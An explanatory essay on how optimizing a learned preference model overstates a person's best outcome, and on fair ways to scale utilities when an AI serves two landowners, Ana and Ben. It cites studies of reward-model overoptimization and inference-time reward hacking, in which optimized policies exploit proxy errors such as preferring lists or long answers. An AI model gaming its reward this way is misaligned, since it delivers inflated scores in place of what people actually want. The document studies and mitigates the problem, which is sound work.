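A pessimistic method gives each policy a score that its true utility will probably match or exceed. One way to do this is to fit several preference models, an *ensemble*, and lower a policy's score when the models disagree about it. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested two such rules, the lowest score in the ensemble and the average score minus a penalty proportional to the variance. A much larger model stood in for the human, so they could measure "true" utility directly. With five models, neither rule showed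 any overoptimization in best-of-n, even with 12,500 candidates and a quarter of the preference labels flipped. The plain average did overoptimize with the flipped labels. When they trained the policy instead of using best-of-n, the pessimistic rules also needed a small divergence penalty to prevent overoptimization.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and came to a more pessimistic conclusion. Their ensembles worked better than single models, but the models in an ensemble shared some errors. In one dataset, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half the policy's answers were lists. In another task, summaries doubled in length. Ensembles are good at detecting uncertainty near their training data, but far from it their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way, and then even the lowest score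 is wrong.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proved a version of this for averaged scores. As an ensemble grows, the optimized policy approaches the one that would result from optimizing only the part of the score that all members share. That policy is ideal if the members' errors average out to zero, but flawed if they share a bias.

Ensembles also require more memory and computing time than a single model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for a less demanding way to measure uncertainty within one model. The scores from an ensemble's models also need a common zero before they can be compared, because pairwise choices determine only the differences between scores. For Ana, the AI could set that zero by subtracting each model's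 score for selling the farm from all of that model's scores.

A newer form of pessimism distrusts a policy for straying too far from the starting policy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, begin with what goes wrong in best-of-n. Let true utility run from 0 to 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the model's root-mean-square error on outputs of the starting policy $\pi_0$. The *coverage* $C$ of a policy $\pi$ is the average of $\pi(x)/\pi_0(x)$ over its own outputs. (If a policy always picks one plan and the starting policy picks it one time in 20, $C$ is 20.) Apart from constant factors, the expected shortfall of best-of-n relative to a good policy with coverage $C$ is at most

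$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

once $n$ is large enough. The first term shrinks with more candidates because a good one is more likely to turn up. The second grows because a badly overrated one is too. Even the best choice of $n$ leaves a shortfall that can be proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, where the best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. Cutting the model's error by a factor of 1,000 would then cut the shortfall by only about 100.

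Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a *chi-squared* penalty, based on the squared difference between the probability ratio and 1. The resulting policy is

$$\pi(x)=\pi_0(x)\,\max\!\left(0,\frac{r(x)-c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty and $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under a KL penalty, a plan's probability grows exponentially with its score, so one wildly overrated plan can take over. Here it grows only in proportion to the score above the cutoff $c$. With the right $\beta$ this method matches the best possible rate, and for any fixed $\beta$ its guarantee doesn't get worse as $n$ grows. The right $\beta$ depends on $C$ and $\varepsilon$, however, and nobody knows those in advance.

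The experimental results are weaker than the theoretical ones. On school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, choosing the best of 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With better reward models, the two methods usually performed similarly, and many differences were not statistically significant.

The guarantee is about how good the chosen policy is, but a scale needs a number. A step in Huang and colleagues' proof can supply one, by showing that a model can overrate a policy by at most $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ on average. If the AI knows $\varepsilon$, it can subtract this bound from the score to get a value that the policy is sure to reach. This value is safe to promise Ana, but it is low by design, so it is a strange choice for the *best* she could get.

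### A smaller search

Instead of correcting the winning score, the AI can give everyone the same divergence budget $B$ and redefine the ideal point as

$$m_i(B)=\max_{D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le B}U_i(\pi).$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues show how to estimate the highest *model score* within a budget without training a policy. The AI draws plans from the starting policy, gives a plan with score $r$ the weight $e^{r/\tau}$, and takes the weighted average of the scores. Lowering $\tau$ puts more weight on the top plans and uses more of the budget. In tests on summaries and on safe answers, a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough, though large budgets needed more. Best-of-n came close to the computed limit, while three common training methods fell well short. Giving everyone the same budget therefore makes the search equal only if the AI also uses the same method for everyone.

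If a person's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, a search with budget $B$ gains $\sigma\sqrt{2B}$ over the starting policy's average, so a budget of 2 gains two standard deviations. If that average is also the lower anchor, everyone's scale divides by $\sigma$ times the same constant. This gives everyone's utilities equal variance, and the scale no longer depends on the best attainable outcome. Someone who favors equal budgets because they equalize variance may think a scale should measure something other than the best attainable outcome.

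Another way to limit the search is to stop it where true utility peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under mild conditions the expected true utility of best-of-n has at most one turning point as $n$ grows. If it rises and then falls, there is a single best place to stop. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, replaces each model score by its percentile $u$ (from 0 to 1) and solves

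$$\int_0^1 U(u)\,(1+n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0,$$

where $U(u)$ is the average true utility of plans at that percentile. The left side is the slope of expected true utility as $n$ increases.

Suppose $U(u)=u-0.36\,u^{25}$, so that the model is reliable except near the top. The best $n$ is 11, which gives Ana 0.81 on average, while a hundred candidates give her 0.70. Plans around the 91st percentile are worth 0.88 on average, but no choice of $n$ reaches that average because best-of-n can't select plans by percentile. Choosing the best $n$ therefore protects Ana from a bad plan but still underestimates her ideal point.

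A softer rule picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) found that this reduces overoptimization, especially when the preference model is poor. In one of Khalaf and colleagues' simulations, the model was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, but a well-tuned soft rule still achieved about 10% higher true utility than best-of-n when there were roughly 50 or more candidates.

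HedgeTune needs a sample of true utilities to calibrate it. Khalaf and colleagues got theirs from a larger model, but someone would have to ask Ana for hers.

### Asking the person

If the AI has to ask Ana anyway, it can ask about the plan it found. It would show her a simulation of the flooded field over several years, then check the score with the kind of gamble that defined her utilities. Say the flooded field scores 14, all meadow is worth 10, and selling the farm is worth 2. If 14 is right, she should be indifferent between all meadow for certain and a gamble that gives her the flooded field with probability 2/3 and the sale otherwise. If she accepts the gamble only when the chance of the flooded field is at least 90%, the flooded field is worth only about 10.9 to her.

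The AI then adds Ana's answer to the data, refits the model and searches again, because correcting one overrated plan may bring another to the top. It stops when her answer agrees with the score. This method asks about the plans where errors do the most damage, much as a reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* advised testing the most promising options hardest. Asking Ana is also the only one of these remedies that can catch a mistake shared by every model, because it brings in new information from her.

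The check has its own limits. Ana is judging a simulation, and she may misjudge how she would feel after ten wet winters. Her answers vary, so the highest of several checked values is again slightly too high. She may also adjust her answers to her advantage, because the number affects how much of the farm she gets. The check can catch only overrated plans, because the search never presents her with plans the model underrates.

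### Who bears the correction

Corrections for error affect people with little data the most. Suppose Ana has answered 400 questions and Ben 40, so that the error variance for their top plans is a quarter of the signal variance for Ana and equal to it for Ben. Both top plans score 3, and both lower anchors and averages are 0. Shrinkage lowers Ana's ideal point to 2.4 and Ben's to 1.5. If an equal split of the land is known to be worth 1.2 to each of them, that split now gives Ana 50% of her best outcome and Ben 80% of his. Kalai-Smorodinsky would then move land from Ben to Ana only because Ben answered fewer questions.

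The defence of lowering Ben's score from 3 to 1.5 is that 1.5 is the best guess about his plan, and that leaving it at 3 would reward whoever has the noisiest model. This is a good argument for shrinkage, but it doesn't justify pessimism well, because pessimism deliberately sets everyone's number too low, and Ben's lowest of all.

Equal divergence budgets avoid this problem because they don't depend on how many questions each person has answered. But they favour people whose wishes are close to what the AI would do anyway. Suppose the starting policy picks Ben's favourite wheat plan one time in 20 and Ana's flooded field one time in 2,000. Always picking Ben's plan takes a divergence of $\log 20$, about 3.0, and always picking Ana's takes 7.6. With a budget of 3, the AI can pick Ben's favourite practically every time but Ana's only about 49% of the time, so the scale includes Ben's best outcome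 but not Ana's.

One reply is that the AI knows too little about the flooded field to promise it to Ana. Huang and colleagues' bound supports this. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.02 for both owners, the model can overrate Ben's plan by at most 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Ana's by as much as 0.89. That is a reason to doubt the score, but not to think Ana's best outcome is any worse. Asking her a few direct questions about the flooded field would address the doubt without shortening the search, just as asking Ben more questions would reduce the correction to his score. It is probably fairer to search equally far for both and ask more questions of whichever owner's top plan the AI understands least.

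## The case for scales that do not use the best attainable outcome

Searching for Ana's best plan and correcting its score takes a lot of work, and the plan may never happen. Even if she and Ben agree that nobody will ever flood the lower field, a score of 14 for the flooded field lowers her normalized utility for half and half from 62.5% to 42%, which can change how the farm is divided.

Critics of ideal points think better estimates can't fix this. They want a compromise to depend on outcomes close to the ones people are choosing between, and they have proposed several ways to compare people without using anyone's best attainable outcome.

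### Making a dollar worth the same to everyone

A reader commenting on Armstrong's 2018 post objected that min-max lets extremely hypothetical situations determine behaviour, and suggested setting the value of one extra dollar equal for every party instead. For the farm, the AI would calculate how much utility Ana gains when it spends one more dollar on her wishes, and divide all her utilities by that amount. It would do the same for Ben, then add their rescaled utilities together.

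Someone who hardly cares about money would get an enormous weight, because the AI would divide by a number close to zero. To reduce this effect, the reader proposed replacing the dollar with a small share of everything the parties own, which on a farm would include land, water and machine time. The reader also found the large weight less alarming than it looks, because a party with little use for resources is unlikely to ask for them.

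The same reader later conceded a more serious flaw. Suppose Ana's utility is the logarithm of the amount $x$ that the AI spends on her, so the next dollar is worth $1/x$ to her. If the AI spends less on her, the next dollar is worth more to her, so the AI divides her utilities by a larger number and her weight falls. The AI then spends even less on her. The reader concluded that the amount spent on her would shrink towards zero.

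Whether it does depends on how the AI measures the dollar. If Ben's utility is logarithmic too and the dollar is very small, the weights equal the current budgets $x_A$ and $x_B$. The AI then chooses new budgets $y_A$ and $y_B$, with the same total, to maximize

$$x_A\log y_A+x_B\log y_B,$$

and the solution is $y_A=x_A$ and $y_B=x_B$. The rule simply repeats whatever split it started with, whether Ana had 40% or 5%.

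With a larger unit, the smaller share does shrink. Suppose Ana starts with $4,000 of a $10,000 budget, and the AI measures what each owner would lose if it took $1,000 away. Her share falls to 32% after five rounds, 18% after ten and 9% after twelve. She then has less than $1,000 left to lose, so her weight drops to zero and she gets nothing. If the AI instead measured what each owner would gain from another $1,000, the shares would drift towards equality. Using an equal dollar as the unit therefore doesn't independently determine what a fair split is. The reader still considered it reasonable for an AI learning what one person values, but not for choosing between moral theories, which compete for resources as Ana and Ben do.

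### Nash's product of gains

The slide happens because Ana's weight falls when she gets less. Nash's rule makes it rise. Among the policies that leave nobody below their lower anchor, it picks

$$\pi_N\in\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\;\prod_i\bigl(U_i(\pi)-d_i\bigr).$$

A small change raises the product of Ana's and Ben's gains if it increases Ana's gain by a larger percentage than it reduces Ben's. When Ana's gain is small, a modest improvement is a large percentage of it, so the rule favours her. If the AI can mix policies, Nash's solution also maximizes a weighted sum of utilities in which each person's weight is 1 divided by their gain under that solution. The scale therefore depends on what people get under the compromise, not on the best they could have had.

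On the quarter circle with both lower anchors at 0, the product of the two utilities is $u_1\sqrt{1-u_1^2}$. Its square, $u_1^2(1-u_1^2)$, is largest when $u_1^2=1/2$, which gives (0.707, 0.707) and a product of 0.5. Suppose an error in the preference model adds a fictitious policy worth 1.4 to Ana and 0 to Ben. Ana's estimated ideal point rises from 1 to 1.4, which tilts the Kalai-Smorodinsky line towards her. But the fictitious policy has a product of 0, and mixing it with real policies can't raise the product above 0.5, so Nash's rule still picks (0.707, 0.707).

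Nash's rule removes the need to estimate ideal points, but the AI still has to search for the policy with the highest product of model scores, and that search can select a compromise the model overrates. For example, if the model also gives the invented policy a score of 0.4 for Ben, the product is 0.56, which is higher than that of any real policy.

Nash's rule also depends heavily on the lower anchors. If Ana and Ben are dividing $100, are both risk-neutral and get nothing without an agreement, each receives $50. If Ana would instead have $20 without an agreement, she receives $60. For a jointly owned AI, it is often unclear what would happen without an agreement. The owners might sell the farm, divide the land equally or draw lots for control of the AI, and each possibility gives a different compromise. Kalai-Smorodinsky also needs a lower anchor, but Nash's rule has nothing else to set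 the scale.

Peitler's objection to ranking a coin flip above both of its possible results applies to Nash's rule as well as to Kalai-Smorodinsky. Suppose the best available policies are worth (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). Without lotteries, Nash's rule allows either policy, since both have a product of 0.4. With lotteries, it requires a coin flip between them, which gives each person 0.7 on average and a product of 0.49. Peitler suspects that coin flips appeal partly because people enjoy a fair procedure and because flips break ties and restrain biased arbitrators. He therefore asks readers to imagine an unbiased arbitrator flipping the coin in secret.

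Critics who want to avoid ideal points have to reject one of the conditions of his theorem. He requires that lotteries never improve on the best certain option, and that mixing two equally good solutions gives another one. He also requires efficiency, symmetry, indifference to the units of utility and a weak form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Only relative utilitarianism, which needs ideal points, satisfies all of these conditions. The condition on lotteries is the easiest to dispute.

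### Ranking policies by volume

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) replaces utilities with ranks. Voters who rank a list of candidates don't need a common unit, but an AI that can mix policies has infinitely many of them, so nobody can count how many a person ranks below a given one. *Policy Aggregation* therefore uses volume instead of a count. It describes each policy by how often the policy takes each action in each situation. These descriptions form a solid with flat faces, the *state-action occupancy polytope*. A policy's rank for Ana is the share of the solid's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one.

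Suppose the AI chooses each year between all meadow, half and half, and all wheat. A policy is then a list of three shares of years that add up to 1, and all possible policies form a triangle with one plan at each corner. Ana values the plans at 10, 7 and 0. For a value $v$ of 7 or more, the share of the triangle that she likes no better is

$$F_A(v)=1-\frac{(10-v)^2}{10\,(10-7)}.$$

Choosing half and half every year is worth 7 to her, so its rank is $1-9/30=0.7$. For Ben, who values the plans at 0, 6 and 10, its rank is 0.6.

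The *Borda* version of the method adds up the ranks and picks half and half every year, for a total of 1.3. The *max-quantile* version maximizes the lowest rank. It gives Ben all wheat in about 5% of years and half and half in the rest, so both owners rank the policy above 64% of the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, some policy ranks above at least $1/e$ (about 37%) of the volume for everyone. Their proof uses the average of all policies, which does not depend on anyone's preferences and may be far from the best compromise.

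One experiment tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. Each agent cares about some of the warehouses, and random multipliers put the agents' rewards on different scales. With one agent per warehouse, maximizing the sum of raw rewards produced a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means that everyone does equally well. Maximizing the lowest raw reward produced 0.29, and max-quantile, which uses the volume method, produced 0.02. The multipliers were bound to hurt the two rules that used raw rewards, and the experiment did not include Kalai-Smorodinsky or relative utilitarianism. The Gini index was calculated from each agent's return as a fraction of the distance from their worst policy to their best, so the volume method did well on a measure that itself relies on ideal points.

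Volumes also depend on which policies are feasible. If Ana's best plan were worth 12 instead of 10, half and half would rank at 0.58 instead of 0.7 for her. In this triangle, the rank of the middle plan always equals its min-max score, so an error in the value of a remote outcome distorts both by exactly the same amount. A single overrated plan matters less when there are hundreds of plans, because a typical mixture gives it very little weight.

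Duplicates cause more trouble. Suppose the AI can again sow the wheat in two equivalent directions. The triangle becomes a tetrahedron with two all-wheat corners. Half and half now ranks at 0.91 for Ana and 0.36 for Ben, because so many of the new policies are mostly wheat. Max-quantile then raises the share of all-wheat years from 5% to 31%. In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong asked whether an option that leads to twenty later choices should count once or twenty times. He also objected that a random policy includes options no party would consider sensible.

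In large policy spaces, nearly all of the volume consists of policies close to the average. A random mixture of a hundred plans usually lands there, so a plan one standard deviation above average and a plan two standard deviations above it both rank at almost exactly 1. The ranks then barely distinguish a good policy from an excellent one. Alamdari and colleagues estimate ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies and fitting a smooth curve. If a policy were better than any in such a sample, its rank would come from the shape of the curve.

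### Equal variance

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* favours a version of an equal say that gives everyone's utilities the same variance across the available options. A single extreme outcome has a small effect on this scale. Suppose Ana's true scores for a hundred plans have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model rates her best plan at 5 when it is worth 2.5. A scale from 0 to her ideal point would halve all her normalized utilities, while the variance scale would shrink them by about 8%. Cotton-Barratt also showed that equal variance resists some kinds of lying when people don't know each other's utilities. Its main weakness is that it depends on how one counts policies. Adding another direction for sowing wheat as an option changes the variances, just as the invoice ink did.

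### Postponing most of the decision

Another proposal from the discussion under Armstrong's post is to put off most of the comparison until people understand it better. The parties would negotiate a partial arrangement now, perhaps by giving each an equal share of the resources, and leave the rest to their future selves. People would then judge a scale more by how well it works in the meantime than by its formal elegance. For example, Ana and Ben could each direct the AI on half of the land for five years, and forbid it to do anything they couldn't undo, such as draining an old pond.

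Delay is most attractive when mistakes are permanent and knowledge is growing. The AI could spend the five years learning what each owner likes, which would improve any later estimate of their ideal points. But an equal division of land is already a compromise, and it favours whoever can do more with half a farm. The owners would also have to decide some things right away, such as whether to sign a thirty-year lease.

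The interim arrangement may also settle more than the owners intended, because it can become the lower anchor for later talks. Suppose it is worth as much to them as half and half, 7 to Ana and 6 to Ben. No mixture of the three original plans makes one owner better off without making the other worse off, so if either can insist on keeping the arrangement, they have nothing left to negotiate until the AI finds a new plan.

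### How much each person stands to gain

Defenders of ideal points reply that local measures leave out what a person stands to gain overall. In the discussion of the equal dollar, a defender of min-max objected that it could give very different weights to two nearly identical utility functions. Suppose Ana and Ben value everything alike, except that Ana's next $1,000 would finish a pond and is worth three times as much to her as it would be to Ben. Equalizing the value of that $1,000 cuts her weight to a third of his on every question, even those unrelated to the pond.

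The reader who proposed the equal dollar answered that most real decisions concern small changes, and that the value of small changes limits the value of large ones. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, a thousand dollars can't be worth more than a thousand times the first. But this is only an upper limit, since Ben's first dollar could be worth as much as Ana's even if he has no use for a second.

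A similar complaint applies to Nash's rule. Suppose the frontier is a straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0), with both lower anchors at 0. Nash's rule picks (0.5, 0.5). If a by-law then limits meadow to half the farm, Ana can never get more than 0.5, but Nash's rule still picks (0.5, 0.5). That point now gives Ana her best attainable outcome and Ben only half of his. Kalai-Smorodinsky would move to (0.33, 0.67), where each has two-thirds of their best outcome.

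Armstrong's idea of measuring utility by what people would pay for control gives one reason to care about the difference. The by-law halves the value of sole control of the AI to Ana but leaves its value to Ben unchanged. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, Armstrong could find no similar willingness-to-pay interpretation of Nash's rule or equal variance, so neither seems to measure what a person gives up by sharing the AI.

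A supporter of Nash's rule can answer that the by-law only removed plans the owners weren't going to choose. It didn't make Ana's half of the farm worth less to her or Ben's half worth less to him, and it is hard to see why Ana should hand over land because she has lost options. Ben's complaint is that he gives up half of what he could have had, while Ana gives up nothing. He has a case if each owner starts with a claim to sole control of the AI and then surrenders it, but otherwise his best outcome is only something he would have liked.

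## Does optimizing a learned preference model overstate a person's best outcome?

If the preference model's errors are random, searching for the policy with the highest score overstates a person's ideal point on the scale on average, because the search favors policies whose errors happen to raise their scores. The overstatement is smaller than the gap that most experiments report. They compare the winning policy's score with that policy's actual value, but the ideal point is the value of the best policy, which is at least as high.

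### The top score, the winner and the best policy

Let $r(\pi)$ be the average score that Ana's preference model gives to policy $\pi$, and $U(\pi)$ its true utility to her. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest score and $\pi^*$ the policy that is truly best for her. Three numbers are easy to confuse:

- the *top score* $r(\hat\pi)$, which the procedure reports as her ideal point;
- the *winner's utility* $U(\hat\pi)$, which she would get if the AI carried out the winning policy;
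- the *ideal point* $m=U(\pi^*)$.

If each policy's score is right on average over the answers Ana might have given, two lines put the three numbers in order:

$$U(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\max_\pi U(\pi)=m,$$

$$\mathbb E[r(\hat\pi)]\;\ge\;\mathbb E[r(\pi^*)]=U(\pi^*)=m.$$

The first line holds because the winner is one of the feasible policies, so it can't be better than the best of them. The second holds because the winner scores at least as high as $\pi^*$, and the score of $\pi^*$ is right on average. Van Hasselt proved that the top score averages exactly $m$ only if every truly best policy is certain to get the top score, so the estimate is too high on average if there is any chance that a worse policy outscores the best one.

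The gap between the top score and the winner's utility (Smith and Winkler's disappointment) has two parts, as *Valuing Winners* points out:

$$\underbrace{r(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)}_{\text{disappointment}}=\underbrace{r(\hat\pi)-m}_{\text{inflation}}+\underbrace{m-U(\hat\pi)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

*Regret* is what Ana loses when the AI doesn't pick the best policy. Only inflation distorts her scale. The disappointment reported in a study is an upper limit on inflation, but when regret is large, that limit is well above the actual inflation.

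### A thousand policies

Suppose the AI can carry out 1,000 policies. Their true utilities are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the model adds an independent standard normal error to each. The highest true utility, which is Ana's ideal point, averages 3.24. The scores have a variance of 2, so their spread is $\sqrt2$ times that of the utilities, and the top score averages 4.58. Because true utility contributes half of the scores' variance, the top-scoring policy's true utility averages half its score, or 2.29, and the rest of the score is error.

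The model's score for the best policy averages 3.24, which is the policy's true value. But some worse policy usually scores higher by chance.

The table shows what happens if the errors have a different standard deviation.

| Standard deviation of errors | Top score | Winner's utility | Ideal point | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 3.24 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 | 1.34 |
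| 2 | 7.25 | 1.45 | 3.24 | 4.01 |

Halving the errors from 1 to 0.5 removes almost three-quarters of the inflation, so collecting more of Ana's choices can help a lot if random error is the only problem.

Shrinkage, here by one half, turns 4.58 into 2.29, which is again right for the winner but too low for the ideal point. The reason is that a shrunk score is the expected value of one particular policy. Ana's ideal point is the value of whichever policy turns out to be best, and

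$$\mathbb E\Bigl[\max_\pi U(\pi)\,\Big|\,\text{scores}\Bigr]\;\ge\;\max_\pi\,\mathbb E\bigl[U(\pi)\,\big|\,\text{scores}\bigr].$$

Here the left side averages 3.24 and the right side 2.29. Two policies are enough to see the difference. Suppose both have a shrunk score of 2. After shrinkage, each policy's true utility is still uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Either policy is worth 2 on average, but the better of the two is worth 2.40. With a thousand policies there are many more chances that one of them is better than its score suggests. (In this example, multiplying the top score by $\sqrt{0.5}$ and not by 0.5 gives the right ideal point, but only because everything is normal and independent.)

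### Inflation where the true values are known

Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured inflation and regret separately. They tested eight configurations of one language model, varying how randomly it chose words, whether the prompt contained worked examples, and whether the model reasoned step by step. They treated each configuration's accuracy on a full set of test questions as its true value. They then scored all eight on a small random sample of questions, picked the highest scorer, and repeated this 20,000 times.

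On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, all eight configurations first answered the same 64 questions. The top score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average (inflation), and the chosen configuration fell 0.4 points short of the best (regret). When each configuration instead answered eight questions of its own, inflation rose to 18.9 points and regret to 2.5. On the other three language benchmarks, inflation with separate questions was 6.9 to 13.7 points and regret was 0.3 to 1.4.

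A search can therefore find a nearly optimal option and still greatly overstate its value. Someone who only wants a good plan would be content with a regret of 2.5 points. The overstatement is a particular problem for ideal points, because a scale that uses the estimated value would include the 18.9-point error.

The shared questions helped because each configuration answered eight times as many questions, and because the errors were positively correlated, since a hard question tended to lower several scores together. Ana's preference model has some of the second advantage, because one set of answers determines all the scores. If she felt unusually generous about ponds when she answered, every plan with a pond gets a higher score. The advantage is probably smaller between plans that have little in common.

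Viakhirev and colleagues also proved that inflation never exceeds $\sqrt{(M-1)/(2M)}\,\sqrt V$ for $M$ options whose errors are independent, average zero and have variances that add up to $V$. For the thousand policies with errors of standard deviation 1, this limit is 22.3, while the actual inflation is 1.34. Only a very unusual error distribution reaches the limit, so the variance of the errors alone is a poor guide to how inflated an ideal point is.

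### The gold-model experiments

Measuring how much people like a policy's outputs at every stage of a search would require an enormous number of human comparisons. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a large preference model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which had trained it on human preferences. The researchers used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the proxy and gold scores throughout.

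Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

where RL is reinforcement learning, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and proxy. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it went on to predict the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The proxy scores kept rising, eventually in rough proportion to $d$, although no simple formula fitted them well. The gap between the two scores therefore widened even after the gold score had started to fall.

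Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores fell later and more slowly. When Gao and colleagues replaced their policy, a 1.2-billion-parameter language model, with one of 6 billion parameters, the gap between proxy and gold scores stayed almost the same.

This gap is disappointment. Gao and colleagues didn't optimize a policy against the gold model, so their curves don't include the ideal point. The peak of the gold curve is only a lower bound on it, since the best policy must be at least as good as any that the proxy search reached.

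One of their examples shows how much this matters. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which has a gold score of 0.55. Because the language model can produce the pothole answer, the best attainable gold score for this prompt is at least 0.55. At a hundred candidates, the disappointment is therefore 1.23, but the inflation is at most 0.35. Most of the gap is regret. (The gold model's preference for potholes over sponges is a reminder that it is only a stand-in for people.)

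### Comparing gold-optimized and proxy-optimized policies

Monteiro Paes and colleagues supply the missing comparison in theory. With a penalty of $\tau$ times the divergence, the optimal policy uses the same weights $e^{\text{score}/\tau}$ as their estimate of the highest score within a budget. This holds whether the score comes from the gold model or from the proxy, so one can compute the gold scores of both optimized policies from samples of the starting policy. Let $\mathbb E_0$ be the average over the starting policy's outputs and $\delta=r-U$ the proxy's error. Their result for the regret can be written as

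$$\frac{\mathbb E_0\bigl[U\,e^{U/\tau}\bigr]}{\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{U/\tau}\bigr]}-\frac{\mathbb E_0\bigl[U\,e^{(U+\delta)/\tau}\bigr]}{\mathbb E_0\bigl[e^{(U+\delta)/\tau}\bigr]}.$$

The error is in the exponent, so an overrated output gains weight exponentially as the error grows or the penalty shrinks. Suppose the starting policy picks a dry meadow and a flooded field equally often. The meadow is worth 1 to Ana, and the field is worth 0 because she hates the smell. The model scores the meadow correctly but gives the field 1.5. With $\tau=1$, a policy optimized for her true utility would be worth 0.73 to her on average, and one optimized for the model score would be worth 0.38. With $\tau=0.25$, these values become 0.98 and 0.12, while the model gives the second policy an average score of 1.44. Although the weights change exponentially, regret can't exceed 1 here because the two options differ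 by only 1 in true utility.

If the error $\delta$ is instead independent of $U$ among the starting policy's outputs, it cancels from the second fraction and the regret is zero. With standard normal utilities and errors again, and $\tau=0.5$, the policy optimized for the model score is worth 2 to Ana, the same as one optimized for her true utility under the same penalty. But its score is 4, so the noise doubles the estimate. The noise also moves the policy further from the starting policy, with a divergence of 4 instead of 2, so under an equal divergence budget the policy optimized for the model score would do worse than the one optimized for her true utility.

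Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test their regret formula experimentally because they considered the damage from optimizing a proxy well established. The same calculation could also give the inflation, which is the proxy-optimized policy's proxy score minus the gold-optimized policy's gold score. Given a gold model, this would require little more than samples from the starting policy.

### Errors far from the comparisons

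Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold scores mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn that longer is always better, and the search will find answers far longer than anyone wants. They had seen optimized policies do this in other experiments. Random noise can't explain the fall. They show that if the proxy were just the gold score plus independent normal noise, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher gold score on average, as in the example with a thousand policies.

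The same could happen on the farm. Suppose Ana has only compared plans that flood up to two hectares, and that flooding $h$ hectares is truly worth $3h-h^2/2$ to her. A model that values flooding at 2 per hectare is off by at most 0.5 in that range. If the AI can flood up to ten hectares, the model gives its highest score, 20, to flooding all ten. That plan is actually worth −20 to her, and her best outcome is flooding three hectares, which is worth 4.5. The model therefore overstates her best outcome by 15.5. Noise in her answers doesn't cause this error, and asking her more questions about plans in the original range would not reduce it.

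A model can fit every comparison perfectly and still be wrong by any amount. Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider a data set in which people only compare outcomes within the same group. If Ana has compared dry plans with dry plans and wet plans with wet plans, adding 100 to the score of every wet plan would not change any predicted choice, because only differences within a pair matter. But it would raise her ideal point by up to 100. Such gaps arise easily in practice, for example when developers ask raters to compare helpful answers only with other helpful answers and refusals only with other refusals. A few comparisons between the groups would determine the offset, but someone has to notice that they are missing.

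These errors matter in a search even when they are rare. A model that is badly wrong about one plan in 10,000 has a low average error, but a search that reaches that plan may choose it because of the error. Aminian and colleagues therefore measure error using a formula with an adjustable weight. At one extreme, the formula gives the ordinary mean squared error, and at the other, the square of the largest error. The largest error is the safer guide when the search is unrestricted.

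Extrapolation can also make the estimate too low. If the model predicts that Ana would hate a wetland she would actually love, the search will avoid it, and her reported ideal point may be below the true one. The two-line proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the best policy's score is right on average. Still, the search favors overrated policies over underrated ones, so if a model makes large errors in both directions, the top score will usually come from an overrated policy.

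### A calibrated model

There is a good reply to all of this. A preference model's scores may already be shrunk in the way Smith and Winkler recommend, which makes each one a *posterior mean*, the policy's expected true value given the evidence. The winner's score then equals its true utility on average. Since the winner can't be better than the best policy,

$$\mathbb E[r(\hat\pi)]=\mathbb E[U(\hat\pi)]\le\mathbb E[m].$$

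The top score of such a model is not inflated on average. It is, if anything, too low, as 2.29 was in the example.

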